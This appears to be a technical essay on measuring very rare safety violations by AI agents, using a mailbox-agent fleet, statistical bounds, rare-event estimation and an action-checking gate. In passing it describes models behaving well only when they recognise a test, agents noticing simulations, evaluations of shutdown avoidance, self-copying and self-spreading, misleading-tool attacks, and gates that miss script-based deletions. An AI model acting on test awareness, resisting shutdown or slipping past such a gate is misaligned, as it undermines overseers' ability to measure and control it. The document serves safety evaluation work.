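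This assumes that the company notices every attempt. If its grader catches only a known share of violations (its recall), the bound becomes 3 / (n × recall). In Rahman and colleagues' audit, a text-pattern search missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions. Using that search as the grader would increase the 110 days to about 480, even if its misses were random.

False alarms are a problem too. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless actions would raise about 220,000 flags in 110 days, and reviewers would need 7,300 hours to confirm that they were all false.

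### Why 200 actions are not 200 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the actions in a run are correlated. If an agent understands its instructions correctly, all 200 actions are likely to be clean, and the last 150 add little evidence beyond the first 50.

Survey statisticians handle such groups with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of actions in a run and ρ is the correlation between two actions in the same run. At ρ = 0 the actions are independent, and at ρ = 1 they all have the same outcome. Dividing the number of actions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 200 actions a run and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so a million actions count as about 48,000.

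In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against putting this effective number into the Clopper-Pearson formula. The design effect corrects the spread of an average, but the formula's exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each run has its own violation rate, drawn from a common distribution.

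The choice matters for rare violations. A million clean actions, in 5,000 runs, give these upper bounds:

| Method | Upper bound per action |
|---|---|
| Every action independent | 3 × 10^-6 |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 2.1 × 10^-5 |
| Rule of three with the effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 6.3 × 10^-5 |

Ignoring the correlation makes the bound seven times too low, and the shortcut makes it three times too high. A clean record provides no information about ρ because it contains no violations to check for clustering. The company would have to estimate ρ from a more frequent event, such as deleted newsletters, and assume that lost contracts cluster in the same way.

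Counting runs instead of actions avoids the problem. If 5,000 independent runs are clean, the run-level risk is below 3 / 5,000, or 0.06 percent, however strongly the actions within a run are correlated. That bound is enough for a company that promises each user a limit per run. To limit total harm, the company also has to assume how many violations a bad run contains. With one violation per bad run, the bound is 3 × 10^-6 per action. With 20, as in the clustered fleet described earlier, it is 6 × 10^-5.

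Runs can be correlated as well. Suppose the company tests its agents in simulation on 1,000 different mailboxes and uses each one 1,100 times. If two runs on the same mailbox have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 111, and the 1.1 million runs count as about 10,000 independent runs. The company needs more mailboxes rather than more runs on each, since by this formula 1,000 mailboxes never count as more than 10,000 independent runs.

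Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

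### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur also compared the sizes of eight widely used safety test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items, with the number of trials they would need. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 73 percent chance of giving no harmful answers on the 313-prompt StrongREJECT suite and a 59 percent chance on the 520-prompt AdvBench. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has. At a rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight have that many.

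Showing that a new model is better than an old one takes even more testing. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in harmful answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

Kaur's main measure is how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The model would pass AdvBench cleanly 59 percent of the time at the higher rate and 77 percent of the time at the lower one. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 percent. If the two candidate rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result lowers it to about 7 percent.

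The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a clean result has to shift the even odds by a factor of 100. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes 9,204 prompts. Even for a factor of two, 100,000 prompts are too few once the rate falls below about 1.4 × 10^-5, which is a thousand times the example fleet's per-action target.

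The audit uses assumed rather than measured harm rates, and it puts very different suites on one scale. XSTest, for example, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The arithmetic holds for any of them, but only if the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' messages. These prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

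### Whole runs as trials

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, count whole runs instead of single steps. Their method, LLMCert-T, tests whether an agent picks a suitable tool from a large collection that outsiders can add to. A search program narrows 300 tools to ten, and the agent chooses one from their descriptions. In each round, another language model adds five misleading tools, with labels such as "[official]", after seeing the agent's previous choice. A run succeeds only if the agent chooses correctly in all ten rounds. They did 1,000 runs, each with a newly drawn request and sequence of tools, and calculated a Clopper-Pearson bound.

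For Llama 3.1 8B, the upper bound on the success rate was 81 percent without misleading tools, 50 percent after one round with them and 20 percent after ten. If the rounds were independent and the agent had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in each, only about 1 run in 1,000 would succeed in all ten. A bound of 20 percent from 1,000 runs means that nearly 180 succeeded in all ten. The outcomes within a run are therefore strongly correlated, and counting 10,000 rounds as 10,000 trials would have greatly overstated the evidence.

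A low upper bound on an agent's success rate shows that the agent is unreliable. When the misleading tools required administrator rights that the user did not have, the bound was 65 percent, so with 95 percent confidence the agent chose such a tool in at least 35 percent of runs. Demonstrating safety requires an upper bound on the failure rate. Even if none of 1,000 runs fail, that bound is 0.3 percent. The four agents tested were all small open models.

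*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the failure rate of control software trained by trial and error. Each trial starts from a freshly drawn state, so the trials are independent. A trial fails if the software misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so the software cannot pass by giving up early. Each bound holds only for the level of sensor and motor noise used in testing. With the paper's example limit of a 5 percent failure rate, 59 clean trials would be enough for 95 percent confidence that the software meets the limit.

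Long-running software raises the same question of what counts as one trial. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who has recorded about 10^8 failure-free hours of an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3. They argue that one trial lasts from start-up to shutdown, and that everything the system receives in between is a single input. The client therefore has only as many trials as restarts, however many hours were recorded. Even a restart does not begin a new trial if something carries over from the previous session. An agent that keeps notes between runs has this problem, because one mistaken note can affect hundreds of later runs.

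### Stopping a test early

If an attempt occurs on day 40 of a fixed 110-day test, the company will be tempted to extend the test until the Clopper-Pearson bound for one violation falls below the target, and to extend it again after a second and a third. Each extension gives a bad agent another chance to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would then pass about 11 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

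Sequential tests avoid this by fixing their stopping rules in advance. The best-known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The company chooses two rates, a bad one that it wants to reject and a good one that it wants to accept. After each day, it divides the probability of the record so far at the bad rate by its probability at the good rate. To keep both kinds of error at about 5 percent, it rejects the agent once this ratio reaches 19 and accepts it once the ratio falls to 1/19.

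For the example fleet, the bad rate could be ten attempts a year and the good rate one. After T years with k attempts, the ratio is 10^k × e^(−9T), which leads to these rules:

| Attempts so far | Reject if they occur within | Accept if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | day 119 |
| 1 | – | day 213 |
| 2 | 67 days | day 306 |
| 3 | 161 days | day 400 |

If the fleet makes 100 attempts a year, the test will usually reject it within about a week. But a good agent still needs 119 days to pass, slightly more than in the fixed test, because a stopping rule can't make clean actions more informative. The sequential test mainly saves time on bad agents and lets good ones pass despite an unlucky attempt. It also assumes that the rate stays constant, so the company can't improve the agent during the test.

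### Starting from prior evidence

A confidence bound means that an agent whose violation rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5 percent of the time. It does not give the probability that this particular agent meets the target. To get that probability, the company has to use the Bayesian approach, which means stating how plausible it considered each rate before the test and then updating that prior belief with the test record.

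Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what this means for a clean record. If the observer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, and the program has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean run has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. After 110 clean days, the company could be 50 percent sure that the next 110 days would also be clean, but 95 percent sure of only the next six.

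A more confident prior belief reduces the number of clean days of testing needed. If the company counts an earlier version's record as 60 clean days, it needs only 50 more to reach 110. But more than half of its evidence then depends on a judgement about how similar the versions are. In an extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who requires a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe before the test starts that the system meets the requirement.

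A developer's good track record gives only limited support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer without prior beliefs should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successful versions, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes the developer knows that the first ten met their targets, which is hard to establish for a rate of 10^-8.

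### The limits from 1993 and the replies

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just meets it fails once in 10^10 hours on average. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

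Butler and Finelli also reject the main shortcut, combining several programs that are each easier to test. If three teams write separate versions, and the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at the same time, testers could measure each version's failure rate and multiply to estimate how often two fail together. This works only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, testing cannot confirm independence. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and claim a rate of 3 × 10^-8 per hour, over 300 times too low.

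The mailbox company uses the same shortcut when it multiplies the agents' rate by the gate's. Directly testing the combined target of one loss in ten years would take 30 years. Testing the two rates separately takes 110 days without an attempt and 299 planted attempts, all of which the gate must block. This works only if the gate stops the agents' real attempts at least as reliably as the planted ones. The two 95 percent bounds together also guarantee only 90 percent confidence.

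Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, which may be testable even at very strict targets. They estimate that testing a program that receives one input a month would take 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Agents share some of this advantage, because a company can run thousands of simulated mailboxes at once. The example fleet would need 1.1 million clean runs. If each simulated run cost 50 pence, the test would cost £550,000. Without the gate, the target would be 100 times stricter and the test would cost £55 million.

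Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and similarly conceded that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the length of the test was no longer always the main limit. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program judging the results was correct. The second doubt is particularly serious for agents, because many rules have to be checked by a judge that makes mistakes far more often than the agent is allowed to break the rules. A capable agent might also notice that it is in a simulation and behave better than usual.

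Littlewood and Strigini reject two conclusions that other engineers drew from their 1993 argument. Some engineers concluded that probabilities should not be applied to design faults at all. Others argued that because nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, regulators are right to certify software by its development process alone. Littlewood and Strigini think it is useful for the public to know when the available evidence supports only limited confidence. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as 10^-4 per demand, on what anyone can demonstrate, and call the idea of one limit for all systems "absurd". The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

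Some methods need fewer samples, for instance by testing the most dangerous situations more often, but each of them adds assumptions of its own.

### When the agent changes

A clean record applies only to the version of the agent and the setting that were tested, and agents change often. If the company switches to a new model every three months, it will never complete a 110-day test of any one model.

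For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that even a correction puts earlier evidence in doubt. A programmer who removes one fault may introduce another, with no upper limit on how much worse it can be. They saw no way to gain confidence in the correction except to run the program for a long time without a failure from it. They also found diminishing returns from repeated testing and repair. In one command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, although the total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to surface first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

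A prompt is part of the agent's program, and even a small addition to it can change the agent's behaviour substantially. For example, if the company adds a sentence to stop the agent from deleting receipts, the agent might conclude that it may delete every other kind of message.

Changes to the tools can matter just as much. In Yeon and colleagues' experiment, the model stayed the same, but a few misleading tool descriptions cut the bound on its success rate from 81 to 50 percent in a single round. A record collected with a fixed set of tools would not have revealed this risk. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs must have the same distribution in future use as in the record, because a single new input can cause failures. They also describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped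 working as intended.

A company can compare the old and new versions on the same mailboxes to make use of its old evidence, but this doesn't reduce the testing needed at the strictest targets. The new version's violation rate is at most the old version's rate plus the rate of violations that only the new version commits. The comparison quickly finds large increases. If the new version commits one additional violation per 10,000 actions, then 30,000 actions, or 22 minutes of the fleet's traffic, are enough to reveal it with 95 percent probability. But showing that the additional rate is below 1.4 × 10^-8 takes another 2.2 × 10^8 clean actions.

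The company can therefore treat the old record as prior evidence and discount it, but little published data seems to exist on how large the discount should be. Logging the model version, prompt and list of tools with every run would at least let the company tell which runs used the same setup. If it rents the model from a developer, it also needs to know when the developer changes the model.

Evidence about the gate stays valid longer, because the gate's code can remain the same when the model changes. But it covers only the kinds of attempts that agents have already made. If the old agents deleted messages one at a time, and a new model writes scripts that delete hundreds at once, the company has to test the gate again.

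## Estimating violation rates too low to observe directly

The company's 110-day test takes so long because it only counts violations. A run in which the agent nearly deleted a contract counts the same as one in which it never came close. But a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, so even a run without a violation contains some information about how likely one was. Researchers have found several ways to use this information, or to provoke violations and then correct the estimate to account for that. These methods can estimate some rates near one in a billion from a few thousand samples, though so far mostly for short texts.

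### When a search finds nothing

The Alignment Research Center's essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. Developers usually ask a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to look for inputs that trigger such suggestions. They then train the model until those inputs no longer trigger them. Even if the red team finds no dangerous inputs, some very rare ones may still exist.

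The essay therefore treats the red team as a random process that produces inputs, each with some probability of being dangerous. If that probability is one in a billion, the red team will almost certainly find no dangerous inputs, but users who send the model billions of requests might find one.

A sensitive estimate could also reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use, which gives it a tiny probability of causing harm in tests. A harmless model's probability would be much lower still, because it would hardly ever carry out a complex harmful plan by accident, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two.

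Any such estimate requires a way to detect harm. A simple program is enough to detect unapproved deletions, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it does not know how to build a good enough detector for catastrophes in general.

### Importance sampling

The standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event is importance sampling. The tester samples from a modified model that misbehaves more often, and gives each violation a smaller weight to correct for this. With N outputs from the modified model, the estimate is

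estimated rate = (1 / N) × Σ v(y) × p(y) / q(y)

Here v(y) is 1 if the output y contains a violation and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the original model produces y, and q(y) is the probability that the modified model does. The ratio p(y) / q(y) is the importance weight. A tester with access to both models can calculate it exactly, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

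Suppose the mailbox agent can lose a contract in only two ways. It can delete the contract directly, with a probability of 2 × 10^-7 per run, or write a script that deletes the whole folder, with a probability of 8 × 10^-7. The modified model does each of these in 10 percent of runs, and the company tests it in 1,000 runs. (In reality, each way would include many different texts with different weights.)

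| How the agent loses the contract | Original model | Modified model | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 runs | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes it directly | 2 × 10^-7 | 0.1 | 2 × 10^-6 | 100 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| Writes a script | 8 × 10^-7 | 0.1 | 8 × 10^-6 | 100 | 8 × 10^-7 |

The contributions add up to 10^-6, which is the true rate. The number of violations varies by chance, so the estimate will typically be off by about 8 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 170 million runs to be as precise.

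The method fails if the modified model almost never produces one kind of violation. Suppose it deletes contracts directly in 10 percent of runs but writes the script in only 1 in 100 million. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no script, so the estimate will be about 2 × 10^-7, which is five times too low, and nothing in the results will show the error. A script will appear in about one in 100,000 such tests, and its weight of 80 will raise the estimate to 0.08, or 80,000 times the true rate. The average over all possible tests is still correct, but this doesn't help a company that runs only one. The modified model therefore has to make every way of breaking the rule more likely, by roughly the same factor.

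### Retraining a copy of the model

It is hard to train such a model when violations are too rare to provide examples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, start with a copy of the original model and retrain it in small steps:

1. The copy writes 128 texts.
2. A score measures how close each text came to the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the score is the average log-probability of that word across all positions, so it is informative even when the word never appears.
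3. A penalty measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved away from the original model's.
4. The training program adjusts the copy to increase the score minus a multiple of the penalty. It raises the multiple when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.
5. After 300 rounds, training stops. The copy then writes new texts, and the importance sampling formula turns them into an estimate.

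The score need not match the violation exactly. If the violation is gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, a score based only on the delete command could be enough. This score would also favour delete commands that fail for lack of permission, but that only wastes samples. A score that leaves out some kinds of violation is more dangerous, because the copy may then produce them too rarely, like the script in the example.

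Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In most cases, the event was a particular word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely from the models' next-token probabilities, which let them check estimates down to 10^-9.

For events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Training each copy took another 38,400 texts, but the method still used about 950 times less computation in total than ordinary sampling.

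The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, it reduced computation by at most a factor of 11. For the most common of these events, which had a probability of 0.7 percent, it used about 150 times as much computation as ordinary sampling because of the training.

Estimates accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough for some decisions. If the company estimated a rate of 10^-10 serious attempts per action, its agents would very probably meet the target of 1.4 × 10^-8. If it estimated 5 × 10^-9, it couldn't tell whether they met the target, since the true rate could be 5 × 10^-8. The company also couldn't check whether its estimates were this accurate. Yang and colleagues point out that the importance weights in a sample can look even while the sample misses whole groups of violations.

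### Copying the most suspicious drafts

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and spend more of the effort on outputs that seem to be heading towards a violation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach from physical simulations.

Suppose the model has started 100 texts, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, 98 of them look harmless and two look suspicious. The method randomly draws 50 texts from each group, so it drops many of the harmless texts and makes about 25 copies of each suspicious one. It then divides each group's total weight equally among its 50 texts, which gives each harmless text a weight of 0.0196 and each suspicious one 0.0004. The model continues all 100 texts to the next checkpoint, where the method groups and copies them again. The final estimate is the total weight of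 the texts that contain a violation. If only five texts contain one, and each has a weight of 0.0004, the estimate is 0.002.

The estimate is right on average however the tester groups the drafts, because every word comes from the original model, but the grouping affects how much the estimate varies. In one experiment, a small model continued a children's story, and the probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 × 10^-5. With 14,336 samples per test, ordinary sampling would find no toxic continuation in 84 percent of tests, while the best version of the method returned zero in 3 percent. This version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, but the spread of its estimates was still larger than the probability itself.

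Grouping the drafts by how toxic they already were made the method worse than ordinary sampling, because the beginning of a toxic story often looks harmless. The best version grouped early drafts by the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For a request about illegal goods that the model answered harmfully in 0.25 percent of samples, the method's estimates averaged 0.31 percent. Two methods that sample from a modified distribution gave 0 and 0.57 percent.

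The saving is far smaller than with a retrained copy, although the two studies tested different events. But the tester can reuse the samples if the definition of a violation changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a test, the true probability of the event rose from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Estimates from the versions that used activations were still within about 2 percent of the true value on average, but those from the two comparison methods were about 60 percent too low, because these methods had concentrated on the narrower event. If the company had stored its earlier runs, it could reuse them whenever it added a new kind of violation to its list.

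### Estimating from internal activations

The Alignment Research Center hoped to estimate risk without finding any harmful inputs. Its method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the resulting distribution of activations in the network's first layer, then in each later layer through to the output. The output distribution gives an estimate of the probability of harm.

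Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and the feature responsible for each is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. But if the same inputs activate all of them, it could be as high as 1 in 100, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the method captures the connections between features. When the center published the essay, its method had not yet outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

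Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who took part in that research, turned the problem into a benchmark and called it low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often, on random inputs, a small model's most likely next token is a particular rare token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one. The older methods that search for inputs producing the token often found none for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Another older method splits the activations from many inputs into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent. It tends to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

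The new method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. It records the model's final activations for many inputs and fits a probability distribution to them.
2. It draws a population of points from this distribution and calculates how far the target token is from being the model's first choice at each point.
3. It sets a threshold, discards the points that fall short of it and replaces them with copies of the others.
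4. It moves the copies around at random, guided by the fitted distribution, but rejects any move that takes a point back below the threshold.
5. It raises the threshold and repeats the last two steps until the target token is the first choice.

The estimate is the product of the shares of points that passed each threshold. For example, if a tenth of the points passed each of nine thresholds, the estimate would be 10^-9.

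Parulekar and Liu tested the methods on 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which Wu and Hilton had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. The models had one, two or four layers. The new method's estimates were centred closest to the truth but were more scattered than the recombining method's. Some of the new method's estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution did not match the most extreme activations.

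Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the recombining method scored better because of its upward bias. A company deciding whether its agents might lose contracts should probably prefer it too, since an overestimate only leads to unnecessary testing. Parulekar and Liu also describe 2026 work by Wu and colleagues, who estimated probabilities in wide, untrained networks with random weights without drawing any samples, and sometimes did better than ordinary sampling. This is close to what the center originally hoped to do in trained networks.

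### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The methods described so far estimate the probability of one event under fixed conditions. A deployed model also receives untested prompts, and the most dangerous of these may account for much of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how dangerous the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows.

They begin by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 in n prompts exceeds, extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

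−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

where C and s are constants. They fit the constants to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extend the curve to larger n.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 mailboxes and finds that the most dangerous one has a violation probability of 10^-4 per run, while the tenth most dangerous has 10^-8. One test run per mailbox would almost certainly have shown no violations. The exponent halves, from -8 to -4, between the 1-in-100 mailbox and the 1-in-1,000 mailbox. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in rarity, the worst of 10,000 mailboxes, which is one day's work for the example fleet, will have a violation probability of about 1 in 100. The worst mailbox so far will have a probability of about 1 in 10 after ten days and about 1 in 3 after 100 days.

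In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could read directly from the model instead of sampling many answers to every prompt. When they used 900 prompts to forecast this probability for the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

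Across all the sizes and models they tested, this share was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of using only the worst ones.

In another experiment, more relevant to agents, a model received one of 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and answered questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 0.05. But the model only chose between two written answers, and Jones and colleagues caution that it might act differently in an open-ended situation.

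The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and users may give it new kinds of work. The largest deployments in the experiments had about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, so the experiments did not check longer extrapolations.

### Violations that need several steps

Some violations require several actions, such as the three-step disclosure of a doctor's letter through the mailbox agent's notes. How fast the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on what an incomplete attempt leaves behind. If the system erases the notes after each incomplete attempt, the agent has to take all three actions in a row, but if the notes remain, a later run only has to share them.

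Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive formulas for both situations. An attempt here is one try at one step. If the violation has k steps, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent makes B attempts in total, the probability that it completes the violation is approximately

B × p^k if every failure restarts the chain

(B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress

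If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and that run can begin at about B different attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, in about B^k / k! ways. For three steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and 100 attempts, the risk is about 1 in 10 million with restarts and 1 in 6,000 without. Both formulas are accurate only for small risks. If the agent can save its progress only at certain points, the risk lies in between.

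Complete chains of steps are often too rare to observe, so evaluators test each step separately, starting from a situation they have prepared. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues did this with tasks an AI might need to master to spread on its own. One task had four steps, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided tests of every step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results to calculate how many attempts could be allowed while keeping the probability of completing the task below 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

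The calculation starts, like the earlier bounds from clean records, with the highest rate compatible with the results. If all four steps are equally likely to succeed, which is the worst case for these bounds, 40 clean tests imply

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025

so p is at most 8.8 percent. Four successes in a row then have a probability of at most 6 × 10^-5. In 169 attempts, such a series can begin at 166 places, which keeps the total just below 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress, it only needs four successes in any order of successes and failures. The probability of that is 0.8 percent in ten attempts and 1.2 percent in eleven, so the same record covers only ten attempts.

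| Four-step task | Every failure restarts the chain | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts covered by ten clean tests of each step | 169 | 10 |
| Clean tests needed to cover a million attempts at a risk of 1 in 10,000 | about 1,200 | about 16 million |

If an agent has to start over on each attempt, testing the steps separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole chain. Keeping the total risk across a million attempts to 1 in 10,000 requires the probability of completing the chain in a single attempt to be no more than about 10^-10. Demonstrating that by testing the whole chain would take about 37 billion trials without a violation, compared with 1,200 tests of single steps. A company can therefore make a violation much less likely, and much easier to test for, by erasing an agent's notes and temporary permissions after each run.

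This efficiency comes from multiplying the steps' probabilities, which is only valid if success at one step does not make the next more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step violation in which both steps have the same cause. Suppose the agent misunderstands its instructions in 1 run in 1,000 and thinks it may share medical letters with a certain colleague. In those runs it always completes both steps, and in the others it completes neither. Testing each step separately, in new runs, would correctly find a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million for the whole violation, but the true probability is 1 in 1,000, because an agent that has taken the first step is certain to take the second. With four steps, the multiplied estimate would be 1 in a trillion, while the true probability would still be 1 in 1,000.

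The bounds therefore hold only if each step's probability stays below its limit after every possible history, not just on average. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, one correct deletion made a later forbidden one much more likely, which indicates that real agents can violate this condition. Testing each step separately cannot reveal this, because each test starts from a situation the tester prepared.

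Prepared situations can also differ from real ones because an agent that reaches the third step by itself may have gathered information that the testers didn't include, or found a route that skips a step. Højmark and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis, cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, that estimates from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### From short texts to agent runs

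Of these works, only *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses a record from real agents, and it had no long series of real attempts to check its bounds against. The experiments on the other methods covered short texts, single answers, multiple-choice questions or single tokens, so they don't show how well those methods would work over 200 actions.

Importance sampling is especially difficult for long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. The agents in the mailbox log wrote an average of 60,000 tokens per run. If the modified model's probability for each token typically differed from the original's by 10 percent, independently from token to token, the weights of 50-token texts would typically vary by a factor of about 2. For 60,000 tokens, the factor would be about 4 × 10^10, and a single run could dominate the estimate.

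The company could limit this by using the modified model only at a few critical moments, for example when the agent decides whether to delete a message. The ratio for every other token would then be exactly 1. But violations at other moments would remain as rare as before, so the test would almost never show them.

Copying suspicious drafts seems easier to adapt. A tester can duplicate a simulated mailbox after any action and let the agent continue from each copy, without calculating the probability of any text. The hard part is recognising a dangerous run many actions before the violation. A company that rents its model from a developer probably can't see the activations, which worked best for this in the story experiment. It usually can't retrain a copy of the model either, so the developer would have to do these tests.

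The company also needs an average over many mailboxes, but the retrained copies and the Weighted Ensemble tests each apply to only one prompt. It could estimate the violation probability for each of several hundred mailboxes, then use the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the worst cases. Errors in the individual estimates would carry over into the forecast. The curve is determined by the ten mailboxes with the highest estimates, and these would tend to be the ones with the largest overestimates.

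Before using any of these methods, the company could test them on a violation that is common enough to count. Its agents wrongly delete about 4.5 newsletters per 10,000 actions, so a few days of ordinary simulated runs would give a precise rate to compare with each method's estimate. A method that fails this check is useless for contracts. Even a method that passes might miss some of the ways that agents lose contracts, such as running a script that deletes a whole folder. A high estimate is easier to act on than a low one because it comes with examples of violations that the company can inspect and try to prevent.

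## Checking each action before it runs

If a company cannot establish how rarely its agents try to delete a contract, it can rely more on the gate, which is more like the protective functions in IEC 61508 than the agent is. The company then has to show that the rate of attempts, multiplied by the share the gate misses, is low enough. Testers can measure that share by giving the gate forbidden actions, without waiting for an agent to attempt them.

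The share of violations the gate misses still depends on what the agents attempt. Suppose a gate misses 1 in 1,000 single deletions but half of the scripts that delete a whole folder. If 1 percent of the planted attempts are scripts, the measured miss rate will be about 0.6 percent. If agents use scripts in 20 percent of their real attempts, the gate will miss about 10 percent of all real attempts.

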